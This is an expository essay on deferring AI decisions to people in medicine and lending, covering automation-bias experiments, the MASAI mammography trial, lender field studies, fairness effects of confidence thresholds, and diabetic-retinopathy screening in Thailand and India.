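A lender that distrusts its model's estimate for an applicant with 300 months of credit history can give the file to an underwriter, and a hospital can give an unusual scan to a radiologist. This helps only if the person decides the case better than the model would have. Most studies of deferral, including those of CoDoC and decision referral, use decisions that people made without the model to estimate the benefit. This assumes that people will judge a case the same way after learning that the model deferred it to them.

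### Telling a doctor that the model has declined

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients described in writing, all with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The clinicians had no model for the first three cases. For the other six, a randomly chosen half saw the model's score for every disease. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score and a few right ones.

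The table covers the decisions where the model was wrong or, in a few cases, withheld a correct score. The last two columns give the share of patients without a disease who got treatment for it and the share of patients with a disease who did not get treatment for it.

| Setting | Right decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
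| Score withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the disease was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still shown for other diseases may also have drawn their attention. Or clinicians may have treated less readily towards the end of the survey. This would explain why missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, since the cases without a model always came first.

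Familiarity with decision-support tools seemed to help. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so it is unclear whether training would produce the same benefit.

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred on all of the photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right for exactly half. They varied whether participants saw that guess and whether they learned of the deferral:

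| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% right | about 56% right |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

The notice may have helped because participants realized that the photograph was difficult and examined it more carefully. Showing the model's guess without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Even without seeing the guess, participants tended to give the same answer as the model when it was right, so a right guess had less room to raise their accuracy.

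Without the model's guess, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, which is no better than chance. A small animal on the horizon, for example, is hard for both people and the model to see. Deferring such cases to a person adds little, however carefully the deferral message is worded.

The two experiments suggest that a system should announce that it is deferring and hide its guess, but this is less safe when the model answers only part of a case. Chest software that checks for several findings could easily create the situation Jabbour and colleagues studied if it reports on some and defers on others.

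### Readers who see a wrong suggestion

If a model fails to recognize an unfamiliar case, the radiologist receives a confident wrong answer instead of a deferral. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, studied how 27 radiologists responded to such answers. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

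| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, in which case these gaps overstate the harm compared with reading alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions that the system was simulated, so the results may not carry over directly to a real product. Even so, the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

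Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

An unfamiliar disease is more likely to be missed when the software marks nothing than when it raises a false alarm, which at least makes the reader look at something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at these mammograms less closely. Having a radiologist read every film is therefore a weaker safeguard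 if the radiologist sees the model's answer first.

### Splitting cases instead of sharing them

In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues examined why good software might fail to help good radiologists. They paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without the software's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They judged the readings against the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists.

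The software was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the software was confident that a disease was absent and worsened it when the software was uncertain. The clinical history, which the software did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the standard.

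The radiologists did not ignore the software. Agarwal and colleagues found that they made two mistakes in combining its prediction with their own judgement. In simplified form, their updating followed

log(new odds) = log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the software's evidence)

where b would be 1 for someone who weighed the evidence correctly. The radiologists' b was below 1, so they gave the software too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same shadows on the same film.

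Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, or 20%. The software's prediction would multiply the odds by 6 if it were independent evidence. Because the radiologist has already counted most of the information the software used, the right factor is 1.5, which gives a probability of 27%. If b is 0.5, the radiologist instead multiplies the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4, which gives 38%. If a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, treatment is worthwhile above 33%. The prediction therefore leads the radiologist to treat a patient from whom they would otherwise have correctly withheld treatment.

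Agarwal and colleagues prove that trusting the software too little cannot by itself make a decision worse. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. They conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the software alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. In their calculations for one group of lung findings, the best split made fewer serious errors than radiologists alone and saved about $5 of the roughly $10 cost of a reading.

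Like the wildlife experiment, this supports deferring cases without showing the model's guess. But the calculation uses readings by radiologists who did not know that a system had selected certain cases for them, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change what radiologists expect. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did rate cases as slightly harder when the model deferred.

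### A hundred thousand women in Sweden

The MASAI trial, the largest randomized test of people and software together, had results more favourable to sharing cases. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with ScreenPoint Medical's software, which scored each exam from 1 to 10. Exams scored 10, about a tenth of the total, went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but first read the images without the software's marks, then turned them on.

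*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening detected 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists in the software group. The share of false alarms was about the same in both groups. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial showed that the new procedure was not materially worse but did not establish that it prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without.

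MASAI differs from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in its task and software. Its radiologists were also told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This rule gives radiologists fewer chances to make the mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues describe. The trial is strong evidence that, with a well-designed procedure, radiologists using software can perform better than two radiologists without it.

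The trial provides much less evidence about unfamiliar cases, because the software assigned the second reader by predicted risk of cancer. An unfamiliar tumour that the software scored at 3 would get one radiologist, who could see the reassuring score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites earlier studies in which only 45% of interval cancers had the top score on the previous mammogram, so more than half would have had one reader under the trial's rules.

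The software failed to process 342 exams, which then got standard double reading. That was a sensible fallback, but a technical failure is easy to notice. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, so the trial could not show how radiologists would cope if a new scanner made the software's scores unreliable.

### Which doctor receives the lesion

In dermatology, whether passing on a case improves the decision may depend on which doctors are available. In the test of rare and atypical skin tumours by Anriot and colleagues, the better version of PanDerm was nearly as accurate as the most experienced physicians and much more accurate than the least experienced ones. A clinic that passed a random selection of PanDerm's cases to its least experienced doctors would lose accuracy. Passing on only the cases that PanDerm gets wrong could still help, if those doctors don't get the same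 ones wrong.

The averages can't show whether physicians decide deferred cases better, because physicians and software worked separately and nobody received a deferred case. Years of experience also only roughly reflect the difference between a general practitioner and a dermatologist. A general practitioner may not need to name a rare cancer, though, only to recognize that the lesion needs a specialist. A notice that the software has deferred the case could prompt that referral, as long as the doctor doesn't read it as reassurance.

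### Underwriters against the score

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each application to an algorithm or to its human underwriters. The lender buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, according to slides of the same title. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

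People and the algorithm performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come mostly from riskier or more complex loans. Those are the loans a lender would be most inclined to send to a person. This is evidence against the assumption that human judgement is most valuable on hard cases. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, because the lender may have made thousands of complex loans of the same kind.

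Other studies test whether people can improve on a score they can see. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment with 428 lenders that relied on a machine-generated credit score, and let a random group adjust the score at their discretion. The slides on the car-loan experiment summarize the result as an incremental improvement over the machine's recommendations. The slides also cite research suggesting that underwriters can pick up more nuanced information when an applicant's credit file is thin.

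Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender. According to their slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, loan officers decided alone until 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided after seeing the model's recommendation, and they may approve applicants whom the model would refuse. For loans made in 2024, officers added more profit when they gathered and used more "soft" information (facts that don't appear in the standard data), and less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's. At another Chinese lender, which Liu studied, officers could find soft information by telephone.

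When officers override the model's refusals in this way, the lender learns how some applicants the model would have refused repay their loans. But the officers choose which of these applicants to approve, so good repayment by those borrowers would not mean that the model's other refusals were mistaken.

A lender's best reason to refer an unfamiliar applicant to an underwriter is that the underwriter can find out something new, such as why the applicant's credit file is so short. An underwriter who only rereads the same file has no obvious advantage over the model, and the European right to a human review does not by itself give the reviewer more information.

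### Rare errors, growing trust and fading skill

The value of a human check also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a reader corrects half of a model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right ones wrong. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the same share as in Dratsch and colleagues' test set, the reader corrects 150 and introduces 35 new errors. If 10 are wrong, the same reader corrects 5 and introduces about 50, so the check adds errors overall. Deferral is meant to avoid this by giving the reader mainly cases the model is likely to get wrong.

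Deferring only some cases can also give people more time for each one. In the wildlife project, deferring 1% of photographs would leave a person about 1,000 to check each month instead of 109,000, which would take roughly three hours instead of 302. But a detector for a rare disease may flag mostly ordinary scans, and readers who keep finding nothing unusual may stop looking carefully.

Radiologists' responses to software also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that detects clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year, while the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have been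 checking it less. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring about ordinary cases, but a few missed unfamiliar cases would not show up in the death rate.

Long reliance on software might also weaken the skills that a deferred case requires. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without software that points out growths in the bowel, before and after they had begun using it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

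The fall is large, but the study did not assign the software at random. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the software instead of losing skill. It is still unclear whether radiologists and dermatologists would lose skill. The risk seems greatest where a model takes over most ordinary cases, because doctors then get less practice at recognizing what is normal.

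### A trial with unfamiliar cases

None of these experiments selected cases for being unlike the model's training data. Jabbour and colleagues used common illnesses, the wildlife model deferred on ambiguous photographs, and MASAI sorted women by risk. The assumption that a person will do better is safest for obvious mismatches, since any radiologist can see that an abdominal scan is not a chest scan. It is least certain for a rare disease that looks like a common one, because the resemblance may also fool the doctor.

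To test whether doctors decide deferred cases better, researchers could take a model trained without certain diseases and randomly assign doctors to read cases without the model, with its answer, with a deferral that hides its guess, or with a deferral that shows its guess. The doctors should include both general practitioners and specialists. Biopsies or long follow-up would have to establish the correct diagnoses, and the results should report missed diseases and false alarms separately.

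Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 360 independent decisions on unfamiliar cases in each group, and somewhat more if each doctor judged several cases. A test made up mostly of unfamiliar cases would need fewer readings, but it would make the doctors more wary than usual. If only one case in 100 were unfamiliar, each group would need about 36,000 readings. A trial of that size is possible, since MASAI had about 53,000 women in each group.

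Lenders could run a simpler trial by randomly assigning each applicant flagged by a detector to the model or an underwriter, then comparing profit per application instead of per loan. Suppose each repaid loan earns $50 and each default loses $500. If the model approves all of its 100 applicants and 10 default, the lender loses $500. If the underwriter approves 60 of another 100 and three default, the lender makes $1,350. The lender doesn't need to know whether the other 40 would have repaid, because a refused applicant produces neither profit nor loss. It would need far more applicants than this to rule out luck, and it would have to wait until the loans were repaid or defaulted.

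## Who bears the cost when a model declines to answer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same loss, d. In practice the loss depends on what happens to the person next. When ChestLink doesn't clear a chest film, a radiologist reads it, as would have happened without the software. At the two NHS hospitals that used DERM, a dermatologist remotely reviewed the patients whose moles the staff could not submit. When a phone app can't assess a spot that someone checks at home, no dermatologist automatically reviews it, and the person may book an appointment or do nothing.

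If a credit model doesn't score an applicant and the lender has no manual underwriting, the lender refuses the applicant, just as it would if the model had predicted a default. Suppose a lender refuses 100 unscored applicants and 80 of them would have repaid. The lender has made 80 mistakes, but the model's selective risk includes none of them because it measures only errors on applicants the model scored.

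### When the average improves and one group does worse

Abstention can also affect how reliable the remaining answers are for different groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets. In one, a model had to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. Jones and colleagues strengthened this correlation by selecting training X-rays so that 90% showed both fluid and a support device or neither.

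Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training films came from patients with fluid but no device. The diagnosis matters most for these patients, since they may not have been treated yet.

Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On the X-rays, accuracy for patients with fluid but no device rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others. In a test of recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, accuracy fell steadily for blond men, who were rare in the training data. On a language task, answering only half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

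A confidence threshold can affect groups differently because the model's confidence is distributed differently in each group. Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins close to zero, both right and wrong. This usually removes a larger share of a group's wrong answers than of its right ones if the group's margins are mostly positive, and the reverse if they are mostly negative.

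An invented hospital with 1,000 patients shows the effect:

| Patients | Confident, right | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong | Confident, wrong | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, no device (100) | 10 | 30 | 35 | 25 | 40% | 29% |
| Everyone else (900) | 450 | 310 | 120 | 20 | 84% | 96% |
| All (1,000) | 460 | 340 | 155 | 45 | 80% | 91% |

A hospital that checked only average accuracy would see an 11-point rise and miss the 11-point fall among answered cases for patients with untreated fluid.

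These patients can still benefit from the threshold if a radiologist reads the 65 films on which the model abstains. The model then misses the fluid in 25 patients instead of 60, and the radiologist will probably find it in most of the other 35. But the model's errors fall less in this group (58%) than among everyone else (86%). If nobody reads the 65 films, the threshold only removes 30 right answers and 35 wrong ones.

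Jones and colleagues also compared each threshold with a benchmark that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads the abstentions evenly across groups. In the example, the benchmark would keep 57.5% of each group's right answers and 22.5% of its wrong ones, so accuracy for patients with fluid but no device would be 63% instead of 29%. On the real X-rays, the threshold did worse than the benchmark for this group at every level. Hospitals could not use the benchmark, because they would need to know which answers are right.

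For a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, a higher confidence threshold provably raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more, and lowers it otherwise. The group in the real X-ray data started above 50%, but the model made too many confident errors on it for this result to apply.

### Whether fairness-aware methods repair the problem

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model to minimize its average loss on whichever group it currently does worst on, instead of on everyone. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, although a small gap to the benchmark remained on the X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, so developers have to know in advance that chest drains are a problem, and they can't label a disease that isn't in the data.

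More recent methods also change who receives each case. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each patient group, then trained another network to choose among these models and a clinician without giving it the patient's group. Their evaluation measure averages performance over all levels of deferral and penalizes differences between groups. The system scored 97.2% on skin lesions and 92.2% on chest X-rays from white and non-white patients, compared with 95.6% and 91.0% for the best competing method.

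These gains are weak evidence that the method would help in a clinic, because Zhang and colleagues simulated the clinicians. On skin lesions, the simulated clinician was right 98% of the time and made errors at random, but a real doctor may struggle with the same patients as the model. The skin test also grouped patients by sex rather than skin tone.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing abstention methods for checking two broad groups, which can miss differences within them. It also warns that abstaining on low confidence particularly affects small subgroups. It proposes deciding such cases with evidence from the larger group that contains the subgroup. That gives more people an answer, but it could fail for unfamiliar cases, where nobody knows whether the subgroup resembles the larger group.

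Abstention can sometimes make a system fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites 2021 work by Schreuder and Chzhen showing that a classifier that must answer every case cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that abstention can also widen existing gaps, because uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups.

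*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions about people it would rather not serve. A lender could do this by sending those applicants to a manual review that takes weeks.

### Darker skin and uncommon diseases

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, by Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), is the best-known evidence on skin tone. They tested three models on 656 images with pathology-confirmed diagnoses. The models did much worse than in their original tests, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists also did worse on those images, so referring these cases to one would not necessarily have closed the gap. Training the models further on the new images did close the gap between light and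 dark skin.

Evidence on newer systems is still thin, because the DERM study and the 2026 test of PanDerm both included little dark skin.

Abstention rates by skin tone are even harder to find. The published breakdown of the lesions that DERM did not assess sorts them by reason, such as size or ulceration. An overall exclusion rate of 25% could include a rate of 50% among the 5% of patients with the darkest skin, because the rate for everyone else would still be about 24%. Some difference between skin tones is likely because palms, soles and nails are excluded, but the hospitals would have to record skin type consistently to measure it.

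### Noisier credit files

In lending, the gap between groups comes more from the credit files than from the models. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit records for 50 million Americans to data on mortgages, income and probable ethnicity. For people whose mortgage applications had failed, they checked whether the applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. This is a good substitute for the missing mortgage outcomes, though someone might pay a mortgage before a credit card to protect their home.

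In one study, the credit score VantageScore 3.0 predicted default less accurately for minority and poorer applicants. Its area under the curve was 7% lower for minority applicants than for non-minority applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

Blattner and Nelson first tested whether a better model would help. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, then tried separate models for each group and gave the smaller group more weight. Neither change had much effect on the gap.

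The contents of applicants' credit files explained more of the accuracy gap. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file by amount of history, past defaults and whether there was a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types accounted for 46–53% of the gap. The area under the curve was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

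The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce the gap.

A noisy score can lead a lender to refuse a good applicant even if it is right on average. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines the score with the average for all applicants:

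estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average

w = (1 / noise variance) / (1 / noise variance + 1 / variance among applicants)

Suppose creditworthiness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lender approves anyone with an estimate above 1. Two applicants both score 2. If the noise in the first applicant's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight on the score, w, is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.6, so the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If the second applicant's score has that much noise, a standard deviation of 1.1, w is 0.45 and the estimate is 0.9, so the lender refuses the loan.

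Their full model predicts that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. The rest would remain because the groups also differ in their underlying risk of default. The problem can perpetuate itself, since an applicant who can't borrow has fewer chances to build a longer credit file.

These results cover only people who have a credit score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Data Point: Credit Invisibles* (2015) found that Black and Hispanic consumers and people in low-income neighbourhoods were more likely to have no score, though the bureau has since corrected its counts.

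A lender that abstained on the noisiest files would therefore probably abstain more often on minority and low-income applicants. Training a new model on the same files would do little to change that. More informative records might help, which is the best argument for extending credit data as well as improving the models.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system shows how a cautious refusal can do harm. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. People could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist to assess their photographs, while the software could in principle give a result within 10 minutes.

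Google's medical AI rejected photographs below a certain quality because Google had trained it on high-quality scans. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), it rejected more than a fifth of the images in a study at 11 clinics, where nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses believed some of the rejected photographs showed no disease, and spent time retaking or editing them.

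*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to a conflict between the model's quality thresholds and conditions in clinics with few resources. The rejection rate seems to have varied widely, since Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand.

The team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients unnecessary journeys and worry, but it took up the time of specialists who were already scarce.

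Later figures from India show that older patients are most affected. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked the system on 4,537 patients. The software judged 20.9% of the photographs ungradable, compared with 13.1% for a panel of ophthalmologists, so it rejected at least 350 photographs that the panel could read. The software's rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger ones. The ophthalmologists also had more difficulty with older patients, possibly because of cataracts and pupils that don't widen fully, so the software did not cause the whole gap between age groups.

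The software's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%, counting only gradable photographs. Patients with a rejected photograph got a referral, so the system did not wrongly reassure them, but they had to travel and give up time.

### Answering more often or abstaining more often

The case for answering more often is strongest where patients may not reach the next appointment. Let s be the chance that the software finds a disease in a poor photograph, a the chance that the patient attends the follow-up, and h the chance that the specialist then finds the disease. Considering only missed disease, answering is better when

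s > a × h

If 60% of patients see a specialist after the model abstains, and the specialist finds 95% of cases, then 57% of cases are found. Software that finds 80% would do better. In a hospital where a radiologist with the same 95% detection rate reads every deferred scan, the software would have to find more than 95% to do better. The same model may therefore need a lower threshold for answering in a rural clinic than in a city hospital. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle adjust the system's quality threshold.

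However, this comparison leaves out false alarms and false reassurance. A patient who is told their eyes are healthy may ignore later symptoms. Software can also answer too readily. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a different system gave a result for 99.5% of 686 eyes in India. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable, but the software gave a result for 46 of them, including all 21 with cataracts. A clinic relying on it could have sent the patients with cataracts home without noticing that a cataract was blocking the view.

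For lenders, *a* is the chance that someone reads an unscored applicant's file. A score based on two months of credit history might help an applicant whom the lender would otherwise refuse automatically, but hurt one who would otherwise have had a careful review.

Hospitals could estimate s with a silent trial that compares the model's answers on rejected photographs with the specialists' diagnoses. They would also need to record how many patients attend and how long they wait. Patients who never attend would have no diagnosis, so hospitals would have to follow up at least a random sample of them.

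This problem is harder for lenders because they see repayment only for approved applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a lender can make accepted borrowers from different groups look equally creditworthy without treating all applicants equally. Predicting the missing outcomes adds the predictor's errors to the comparison. Lending to a random sample of unscored applicants would avoid both problems.

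Abstention rates by group are much easier to collect than measures that require a biopsy or repayment record. About 60 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between rates of 25% and 50%.
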